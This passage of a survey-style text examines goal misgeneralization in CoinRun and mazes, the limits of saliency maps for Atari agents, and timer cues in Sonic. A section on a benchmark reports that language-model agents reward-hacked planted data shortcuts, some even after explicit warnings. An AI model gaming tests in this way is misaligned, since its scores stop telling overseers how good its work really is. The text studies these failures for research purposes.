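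The second group met the usual standard for generalisation, and they could get past obstacles in layouts they had never seen. But the coin was at the far right of the held-out levels too (p was 1, in the terms used earlier), so running right and staying alive earned exactly as much as fetching the coin.

The same paper introduced a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random. Agents sometimes have to retrace their steps to collect them, so an agent that only ran right would miss some coins.

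### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues suspected that the fixed coin would mislead an agent, and they designed an experiment to demonstrate it, whereas the Q\*bert bug was found by accident. They trained their agents with the coin in its usual place and altered only the test, so they had not introduced the shortcut themselves.

The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In the test levels, the coin was placed at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

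In an intervention test, the agents ran to the end of the level rather than to the coin. They kept the skills needed to get through unfamiliar levels, so the paper classes the result as goal misgeneralization rather than a failure of capability.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the result at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agents lacked. Their results, averaged over ten training runs, showed that agents trained with the coin at the far right again ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. So the shortcut doesn't depend on one algorithm, or on the agent forgetting what it has just seen.

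### Why the score needs a baseline

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a comparison, this rate could be mistaken for evidence that the agent looks for the coin.

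The researchers compared the trained agent with a policy that receives no input from the screen and switches randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. This policy got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so nearly all of the trained agent's apparent success was possible without seeing the coin.

The remaining gap of 3.63 percentage points is probably not chance, because the sampling error on 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points, but it isn't good evidence of coin-seeking. The blind policy doesn't try to avoid enemies or pits, so it will often die before it reaches a coin that the trained agent would have hit by accident. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation. In one level, they saw the trained agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

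A better control is to keep the trained agent and make the coin invisible, so that the agent has the same skill in both conditions. Shah and colleagues did this and found that the average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin. Their agents seem to have collected coins only by running into them by chance.

Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, to calculate how often a policy that ignores the coin would miss it and reach the end of the level. Their agents did so somewhat less often than this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the far right, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. The exact percentages aren't comparable between papers, since Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the original study's authors confirmed using a different baseline.

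### What the actor and the critic learned

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is an actor-critic method. It trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, which turns the image into a probability for each action. The critic estimates the value V(s), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from situation s onwards. If an action leads from s to s′ and brings reward r, training calculates

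δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes that action more likely. PPO combines δ values from many successive steps. After training, the actor alone selects actions.

The researchers tested what the critic had learned by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Saliency maps supported this finding, highlighting the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though the researchers acknowledge that the maps alone can't rule out some influence from the coin.

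The actor's behaviour in the random-coin test fitted at least two proxy goals. It might have learned to keep moving right, or to go to the tall wall that stood next to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

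The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. So the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The researchers describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

They attribute the difference between the actor and the critic to inductive biases, a learning method's tendencies to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The actor and critic also have different jobs, which may be part of the reason. With the paper's reward of 10 for the coin and discount factor of 0.999, a coin the agent is certain to reach is worth 9.5 from 50 steps away and 6.1 from 500. The critic must therefore estimate how close the end of the level is, and the wall is a reliable sign of that. The actor only has to pick the next action, and moving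 right is usually a good choice.

Training also gave the actor no reason to stop at the wall. Every successful episode ended when the agent touched the coin, so the agent had no experience of what to do afterwards. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The permeable wall result is strong evidence against "go to the wall" as a description of the actor's behaviour. It also shows why studying the critic isn't enough, since an agent's critic could value exactly the right thing while its actor has learned to pursue something else.

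### An earlier study that noticed the correlation

Before anyone had moved the coin, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun agent that had trained for about two billion steps and failed only one level in 200. The paper used attribution, a method that divides the critic's value estimate among the features that a hidden layer of the network detects.

One feature responded strongly to coins, and it usually raised the value estimate. In one frame, the network apparently misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. A reader could easily have concluded that the agent was looking for coins.

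Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and they gave this as a reason to be careful with attributions. Suppose the value estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and the total would be the same. But the researchers didn't ask whether the agent would still pursue a coin without the wall, and they never moved the coin.

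To check the feature that detected buzzsaws, the researchers edited the network's weights so that the network could no longer use it. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. This is convincing evidence that the feature affected the agent's behaviour. They didn't repeat the edit for coins. If they had, and the agent had kept completing levels, that would have strongly suggested that it didn't need to see the coin.

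The positive attribution was also compatible with the shortcut because it described the critic, and an actor can ignore an object that raises the critic's value estimate. The team that devised the random-coin test later ran this published model on levels with moved coins. The model ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, just as the team's own agents did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model had trained on the original version of CoinRun and the altered levels came from a slightly different one.

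### Corners, colours, keys and partners

Langosco and colleagues also set up three experiments in mazes. In the first, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. The standard game puts the cheese in a random place, but the researchers trained the agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, following an earlier suggestion by Evan Hubinger. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

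They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, the agents got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

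In the second maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed at random, so it couldn't rely on position. It was then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. An agent with no preference would be very unlikely to choose the gem that often, so colour clearly mattered more than shape to this agent. The experiment doesn't establish that agents in general prefer colour.

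The third maze contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

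Researchers set out to produce all these cases. Shah and colleagues describe one that they say arose without such a plan. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that often demonstrated the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When it was given a new partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, and did far worse than a random policy. It kept following even though its observations included the negative rewards it received.

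Shah and colleagues contrast this with a test in which they flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of capability, which would normally do less harm because an agent that does nothing doesn't accumulate penalties.

Even with this extra case, the experiments don't show how common goal misgeneralization is in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it.

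### Training agents to seek the coin

The simplest remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Goal misgeneralization fell greatly when 2% of the levels were randomised, and larger shares reduced it further.

It is surprising that randomising only 2% of training levels was enough to mostly remove the agent's habit of ignoring the coin. Judging by the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in more than half of randomised levels. With 2% of training levels randomised, ignoring the coin therefore lowers the agent's overall success rate by less than one percentage point. Under the theorem discussed earlier, training could have stopped at a policy with such a small loss.

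Shah and colleagues got a similar result by spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level. Agents trained this way then found coins anywhere in the level. The mazes needed much more variety, so the amount that suffices in one game is a poor guide to the amount needed in another. The larger difficulty is guessing which feature to vary, since, as Shah and colleagues point out, every training environment has many fixed features and it is hard to anticipate which will matter.

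If the generator can produce informative levels but rarely does, training can select for them. Ordinary training maximises the average return, on which a rare kind of level has little effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative based on regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so training that selects high-regret levels will show it such mazes more often.

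They proved that a policy close to the best by this standard cannot misgeneralize in the way their first theorem allows. In their grid-world mazes, the regret-based methods resisted the corner shortcut better than ordinary random sampling, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The approach also wouldn't have helped with the standard CoinRun generator, which never moves the coin and so has no informative levels to find.

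Other proposals bring in information from outside the game:

- In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), a language model supplies preferences, and these train a second reward function. The agent then resumes training in the maze on a weighted mix of the new reward and the original one. The new reward can help only if the language model's preferences favour the cheese over the corner.
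- *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests CoinRun agents that ask a supervisor for help when a measure of uncertainty is high. This relies on the agent becoming uncertain when the coin moves. An agent that pays no attention to the coin may be just as confident as before.
- Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards. Their algorithm, called ACE, then proposed two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose the second, and the agent trained on it for 100,000 further steps.

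After this, the ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that received no human choice and pursued the average of the two rewards got it in 65.42%. Both clearly improve on 59.13%, but the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem seems too strong, because the agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins. The ACE agent also practised on the altered levels before its final test, whereas the standard agent had never seen one. The algorithm belongs to the company where some of the researchers work, and they don't describe it in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

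### Whether the agent had a wrong goal

It may be too generous to say that the CoinRun agent had a goal at all. Perhaps it just had a habit of pressing right and jumping over whatever was in the way. Langosco and colleagues address this with a formal definition. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, meaning the agent's path through the environment:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some reward function R
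- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d), the probability of the path if the policy is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule without any aim

The sums run over all the reward functions and devices considered, and η is the prior weight of each. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old location got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route got 0.07. The definition separated the two kinds of failure as intended, but the researchers had scripted these paths themselves. They didn't apply it to the CoinRun agent, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition never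 specifies what counts as low reward.

It therefore remains unsettled whether the CoinRun agent was goal-directed in this formal sense. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem with a looser definition. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, even if the network doesn't represent the goal internally. By that standard, the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level.

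Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task, and they count it as capable if a small amount of extra training would be enough. Some of what looks like indifference to the coin might not meet this condition. Hilton and colleagues mention that coins never appeared in the left half of the images their agent saw. An agent that has run past a coin would therefore see it in an unfamiliar part of the image and might not recognise it. So running past a coin is better evidence of a wrong goal than failing to turn back for one.

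The ACE result suggests that the agent already had most of the necessary skills. ACE's extra 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the 200 million that the standard agent trained for, were enough to change what the agent went after.

A more basic objection is that no goal was "wrong", because everything that happened in training was consistent with a reward for getting the coin and with one for reaching the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They say that the reward in CoinRun and the mazes is underspecified, and that misgeneralization is then unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match what the designers want. Shah and colleagues likewise distinguish incorrect feedback from feedback that is consistent with several goals.

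The goal was still wrong by the designers' standard, since they wanted an agent that collects the coin. This is also the standard that matters when interpreting the score. Scoring 98% on held-out levels didn't prove that an agent seeks coins, even though the agent had done everything that training rewarded. But the objection is right about the remedy. A better learning algorithm can't recover a distinction absent from the training levels, so the designers have to supply it in some other way.

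The objection is strongest for the yellow gem and the red line, where neither choice is more correct. Langosco and colleagues call that result goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. The objection is much weaker for the keys, because throughout training the agent was rewarded for opening chests and never for picking up a key. It is also weaker for the cheese once the region around the corner had grown, since the agent then encountered many mazes in which going to the corner earned no reward.

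## Planted hints in Atari frames, and how far saliency maps can be trusted

Langosco and colleagues used saliency maps in CoinRun only to support what they had learned by moving the coin and opening the wall. Other researchers have relied on such maps much more heavily, partly because drawing one requires only a trained agent and a picture of the screen, whereas moving a coin requires a game they can edit. The easiest way to test whether the maps are reliable is to plant a cue, so that researchers know the right answer in advance.

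### How a perturbation map works

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, drew saliency maps by blurring one small part of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's output changed. Their agents were actor-critic networks with a memory of earlier frames, and each frame was an 80×80 greyscale picture. The procedure for one map is:

1. Run the network on the current frame and record its logits. These are raw numbers, one per action, which the network then converts into probabilities.
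2. Pick a point (i, j) and blur the frame around it. The blur is strongest at the point and fades over several pixels.
3. Run the network again on the altered frame, leaving the earlier frames as they were.
4. Square the change in each logit, add up the squares and halve the total.
5. Repeat this for points five pixels apart, enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen, and lay it over the picture as a colour.

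In symbols, the altered frame is I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M, where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at (i, j) and falls towards zero further away. If ℓₐ and ℓ′ₐ are the logits for action a before and after the blur, the saliency of the point is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (ℓₐ − ℓ′ₐ)²

The critic's separate map uses half the squared change in its value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues blurred part of the picture instead of covering it with a grey square, because a square adds new edges that the network might react to.

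Suppose an agent has three actions, and blurring different parts of the screen has these effects on its logits:

| Blurred region | Up | Down | Stay | Saliency S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | – |
| Ball | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Empty corner | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Score display | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Blurring the ball cuts the probability of moving up from 63% to 27%, and the map rightly marks the ball as far more important than the corner. But the score display gets the highest saliency, even though blurring it has no effect on the agent's choice. Blurring the display raises every logit by 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits.

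Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found evidence of a similar problem in real agents. They replaced the learned weights in a network's output layer with random ones. That layer has the most direct influence on the action, so a faithful map should change a great deal, but these maps changed comparatively little. The maps became much more sensitive to the learned weights when they counted only the change in the chosen action's output. They used DQN agents, whose outputs estimate future reward, so the problem may be larger or smaller in the actor-critic agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied.

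### Hints at the top of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained agents to score well for the wrong reason, to test whether their saliency maps could detect them. They added a few hint pixels to the top of each frame that encoded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action, then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. A control group trained on frames with random values in the hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

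The researchers stopped training after three million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human baseline. They couldn't tell the two groups of agents apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried.

The control group makes this a fairly good experiment, because maps that simply highlighted any odd-looking pixels would have done so for both groups. However, the agents learned by supervised imitation rather than from rewards, and the hint gave them the answer they were trained to give. The experiment is therefore no evidence of how often reinforcement learning produces such agents. The researchers also don't report changing the hints after training, for example to point to bad moves, which would have measured how much the agents depended on them.

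A more serious limitation is that the experimenters knew where to look. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, note that Greydanus and colleagues verified a map only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. Maier and colleagues have built versions of the Atari console that let researchers compute gradients through its workings and check explanation methods against a mechanism they fully understand.

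Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people who don't know about the hints. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, a control agent and one that used hints, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 chose the agent that used hints. With maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the agent that used hints. The maps probably helped, but 13 students still failed to pick the control agent. All the students saw the videos without maps first, so some may have changed their minds just because they were watching a second time.

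Evidence from image classifiers is less encouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it, but maps of images without the tag gave little indication that the classifier was faulty. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in classifiers that didn't rely on it. The random pixels in the Atari experiment helped to rule out this kind of false alarm.

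Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether classifiers were fit for use. Participants who hadn't heard about the planted signals did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown signals. But a clear result with a known cue is at best weak evidence that the same method would find an unknown one.

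### The Pong agent's winning shot

Greydanus and colleagues also used their maps on agents trained without a planted cue. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

But the saliency maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent attended to "very little besides its own paddle: not even the ball". After the agent hit the winning shot, the saliency centred entirely on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting Pong's determinism by performing a precise series of actions that reliably won the point, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

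This is plausible, given how well fixed sequences of actions can do in deterministic Atari games. But the map is also consistent with another explanation. The method blurs only the current frame, and this agent had a memory. It could have predicted the ball's path from earlier frames, since a ball in flight is predictable whoever the opponent is. Blurring the ball for one frame might then make little difference even to an agent that tracks it closely. Hiding the ball for many frames in a row would test this explanation, and changing the opponent would test the claim about overfitting.

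Greydanus and colleagues' explanation of the second map is also a bit odd. They say the paddles lose their saliency after the shot because neither can affect the outcome any more. This would explain why a critic, which predicts reward, is sensitive only to the ball. But an actor selects actions, and none of them matter at that point, so the ball should be irrelevant to it as well. Saliency measures whether the output changes, which can happen even when the output has no effect on the game.

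### Turning a reading into a test

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that drawing a saliency map intervenes on the pixels rather than on the game. A frame with one blurred patch never occurs in normal play, so the network's reaction to it may poorly predict how it reacts when something in the game changes.

They proposed editing the state of the game instead and letting the game draw the new picture, using Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten so that researchers can control the details. They also proposed a standard form for claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. This forces researchers to make claims that an experiment could contradict. They found one paper that described a diver in the game Seaquest as "misunderstood as an enemy", which is hard to test in any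 form.

Atrey and colleagues first tested whether good Breakout agents recognise a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, as the tunnel's often high saliency suggests. If they do, moving the tunnel sideways should move the saliency with it. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the researchers shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Mirroring the scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't restore the original pattern.

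The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the general claim about tunnels fails. The agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them, since the researchers measured saliency rather than where the ball went.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to keep track of its route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.

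Atrey and colleagues take this as a failure of the maps, because the agent played very differently while the saliency stayed nearly identical. That is fair if the map is meant to explain the agent's behaviour. But the map did highlight something that mattered, since changing only the displayed score made the agent play worse. The map couldn't show how the agent used the score. The intervention doesn't fully settle this either, because a score that counts down from 3,000 may disrupt a network simply by being unfamiliar.

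The third test is the most damaging to casual readings of saliency maps. To the eye, Amidar's enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, as one would expect of an agent that had learned to avoid nearby enemies. The researchers recorded the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames, and then moved the enemies closer or further away themselves. These are the correlations between distance and saliency for the blur-based maps:

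| Enemy | Ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

A negative number means that closer enemies were more salient. Atrey and colleagues describe the relationship as absent or very weak throughout, but the first column shows a modest correlation in the expected direction for all five enemies, so the visual impression had some basis. The correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers controlled the distance, which suggests that something else in ordinary play accounted for most of it. With a kind of map that masks whole objects instead of blurring patches, the correlations after moving the enemies were between −0.063 and 0.039.

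These results show that saliency did not measure how near enemies were, but they do not show that the agent ignored nearby enemies. Finding out whether the agent avoids enemies would require measuring its movements after an enemy appears beside it.

### How researchers use the maps

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed the literature, starting with 90 papers. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 treated salient areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. The survey lists four claims about the Pong agent, including the one about overfitting, but no experiment for any of them.

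Two of the three exceptions, both from Annasamy and Sycara, show how a saliency map can lead to a good experiment. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, an agent that favoured shooting from the left kept doing so after they inverted the arrangement of the enemies, and it failed to clear them.

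The survey is small and several years old, but *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar practice, in which researchers typically draw saliency maps for a single agent in a few situations and inspect them by eye.

Saliency maps are still useful for deciding what to test. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their unsuccessful Ms. Pac-Man agents weren't tracking the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero rather than a penalty. A map can also draw attention to a feature that nobody would have thought to vary, such as the on-screen timer in Sonic.

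Researchers who test such a lead with an intervention have to measure the agent's behaviour as well as the saliency. A dark area on a map is almost as risky to interpret as a bright one, because the agent may remember what was there or get the same information from elsewhere on the screen. A later section describes Pong maps that look reassuring but are misleading.

### Planted shortcuts in a current benchmark

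Researchers now also plant shortcuts to measure how often agents take them. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language-model agents small data-science tasks and told them to score as high as they could on a public test set. The agents wrote and revised prediction programs, which the researchers rescored on hidden data without the shortcut. The benchmark tests what already trained models do, rather than what they learn from rewards during the task.

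In the first task, each row of data has 50 numeric features and a label identifying its source, such as a user or device. The number to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x is the features, β is a fixed set of weights, and b is an offset specific to that source. The features contain no information about b. But every source in the public test also appears four times in the training data, so a program can recover most of the offset by averaging the training answers for that source. The hidden data come from new sources, for which there is nothing to look up.

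In the second task, the training data contains hidden near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the answers are coin flips, so no method can reliably beat 50% without cheating.

Two language models judged the results, and on average they classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rates were 82.5% for the first task, 72.5% for the second and 16.3% for the third. In half of the runs, the instructions also warned that a gain from leakage, duplication or overlapping sources would not count as a success. The warning reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

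"Reward hacking" seems too harsh a term for some of the unwarned runs. The judges were told to count shortcuts that a program reached through ordinary optimisation, and an agent that averages by source is doing what it was told with a column it was given. The 54.0% is harder to excuse, because those agents were explicitly told not to keep such a solution.

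## Sonic: reading the on-screen timer

Greydanus and colleagues had to add their hint pixels to the Atari screen, but the Sonic the Hedgehog games already have a similar cue, a small display of the score and elapsed time in the top-left corner. Saliency maps from an ordinary benchmark provided evidence that agents might be using this display.

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built that benchmark from three Sonic games, with 47 training levels and 11 test levels. Each game is divided into zones, and each zone into acts that mostly share textures and objects but have different layouts. The researchers picked the test acts at random from zones with more than one act, so a test level looks mostly familiar but has a new layout.

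The reward is proportional to how far right the character has moved from the start, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000. A bonus for finishing starts at 1,000 and falls to zero over 4,500 steps, or about five minutes. A reward of 5,000 means getting a little over halfway through a level.

In the official test, an agent practises on each test level for a million steps, and its score is the average over all that practice. In zero-shot evaluation, agents play the test levels without practising on them first. Cobbe and colleagues report that Sonic agents did very well on the training levels but poorly on the test levels without further training.

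That gap suggested that the agents had learned something specific to the training levels, but it didn't show what. Memorised layouts, familiar backgrounds and reliance on the timer would all produce it. So would a shortage of training levels, the explanation given in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The training reward is even less informative, since an agent that times its jumps by the on-screen timer can get as much reward as one that watches for obstacles.

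### Why the clock predicts position

Suppose an agent plays a level in nearly the same way each time and always reaches a certain pit after 12 seconds. It could learn to jump when it sees the pit, or to jump when the on-screen timer shows 12 seconds. Both rules work equally well on this level, but only the first works on a level where the pit comes after 15 seconds.

To discourage memorised action sequences, the benchmark starts each new action one frame late with probability 0.25. But a frame lasts only a sixtieth of a second, and the delays don't add up, so an agent's button presses stay synchronised with the timer. A slightly late jump can still change what happens next, so successive runs are nearly but not exactly the same.

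Nichol and colleagues also tested a program called JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), which ignores the screen, much like the Brute. It explores with simple movements and increasingly replays the action sequences with the best average rewards. Even with the random delays, JERK averaged 1,904 in the official test, compared with 1,489 for agents that started from scratch with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. PPO agents that had first trained on the 47 training levels averaged 3,128, and people averaged 7,438.

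### Three pieces of evidence

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on the 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, then tested them on the other 11 without practice. Their saliency maps, made with Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, strongly highlighted the timer. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which indicate progress too because they slide backwards as the character moves forwards.

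This was worth investigating, but the Amidar experiments in the previous section show that a highlighted display can tell us little about how an agent plays.

The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached 5,000, so an agent can earn the full training reward without seeing the character, the ground or any enemies. This doesn't show that an agent that sees the whole screen relies on the scoreboard, because that agent could be using the obstacles instead.

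Song and colleagues don't report how an agent would do with a completely blank screen. That comparison matters because every step to the right earns reward, so a fixed rhythm of running and jumping might get quite far without any cue from the screen. It is also unclear how the scoreboard agent coped with 47 different levels, since the time alone doesn't identify the level. Perhaps the agent could identify it from the displayed score, or perhaps one rhythm works tolerably well in many levels.

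Finally, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. They did this with two networks, the fairly simple NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA, and these were the mean rewards on the test levels:

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 |

This is the best evidence of the three that the scoreboard did harm, because the researchers changed one part of the picture and performance on new levels improved. The gains are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. Song and colleagues don't give the number of runs, but with three per condition, for example, the standard error of each difference would be about 33, and the gains would be unlikely to be due to chance.

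But covering the scoreboard closed only 2% to 3% of the gap between the agents' scores on the training levels (5,000) and the test levels (about 1,100). Either most of the failure on new levels has another cause, or the agents replaced the clock with another cue, such as the clouds, which were still visible.

A more direct test would return an agent trained on the normal picture to a training level with the on-screen clock set 5 seconds ahead. If the agent then jumped 5 seconds early, it would clearly be relying on the clock. Song and colleagues don't report such a test, so the claim that their ordinary agents read the timer is plausible but unproven.

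### What training can't unlearn

Song and colleagues turned the problem into a simple model. Let s be the true state of the game, such as the positions of the character and the enemies, and let θ identify the level. The agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f produces the part of the picture that works the same way on all levels, g_θ produces the part that is specific to level θ, and h combines them. Both parts contain information about the state, but only a policy that relies on f will work on a new level.

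A stripped-down version of their linear example shows why training may not find that policy. Suppose the state is a single number s, and the agent should respond with the action −s, which brings the state back to zero. It gets two readings. One is always s. The other is c·s, where c is +1 on some levels and −1 on others. The policy multiplies the readings by weights k₁ and k₂ and adds the results. If the only training level has c = +1, and s² averages 1, the cost to minimise is

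½(1 + k₁ + k₂)²

Any two weights that add up to −1 are perfect on this level. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Both slopes are 1 + k₁ + k₂, so both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its starting value.

If both weights start at 0, they end at −½. On a new level with c = −1, the two contributions then cancel and the agent does nothing. Weights of −1 and 0 work on every level, but training can reach them only if the starting weights already differ by the right amount. Longer training won't help, because the slopes are zero once the training loss is zero. Adding a level with c = −1 to the training set helps because k₂ then shrinks to 0.

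In the full example, the state and the readings are long lists of numbers, and the starting weights are random. Training leaves some combinations of those weights unchanged, and on a new level they add noise to the agent's actions. With 10 state variables, 1,000 level-specific readings, 10 training levels and starting weights of variance 1, the paper's formula implies that these leftover weights add about 50 to the expected cost on a new level. An agent that does nothing has a cost of 5. Smaller starting weights would reduce the added cost, and enough training levels would remove most of it. So "can't unlearn" applies when an agent trains on too few levels, and Sonic has only 47.

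The choice of network matters too. In another experiment, Song and colleagues showed convolutional networks only the level-specific part of an artificial image, so the networks could succeed only by memorising. NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even 2. Perhaps surprisingly, the largest network memorised the least. But the experiment used a simple control problem, so it doesn't establish that a larger network would ignore the clock in Sonic.

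The model fits the clouds better than the clock. In a given level, the background at each position is the same however the agent plays. But the character can be in the same place at many different times, so the clock indicates position only if the agent reaches each place at about the same time in every run. The model assumes this correlation between time and position.

### How habits create the cue

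The agent's own policy produces the correlation between time and place, an effect that *Bad Habits* calls policy confounding.

The formal definition compares watching with intervening. Let Φ(s) stand for the features of the state that the agent uses, such as the time. Policy confounding occurs if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch arises in predictions of what happens next. The left side is the reward for action a when the features take those values during the agent's normal play under policy π. On the right, "do" means setting the features to those values and considering every state compatible with them, including states the agent never visits. At 12 seconds, jumping pays off for an agent on its usual schedule. It may not pay off for an agent that has been standing still for the last 5 of them.

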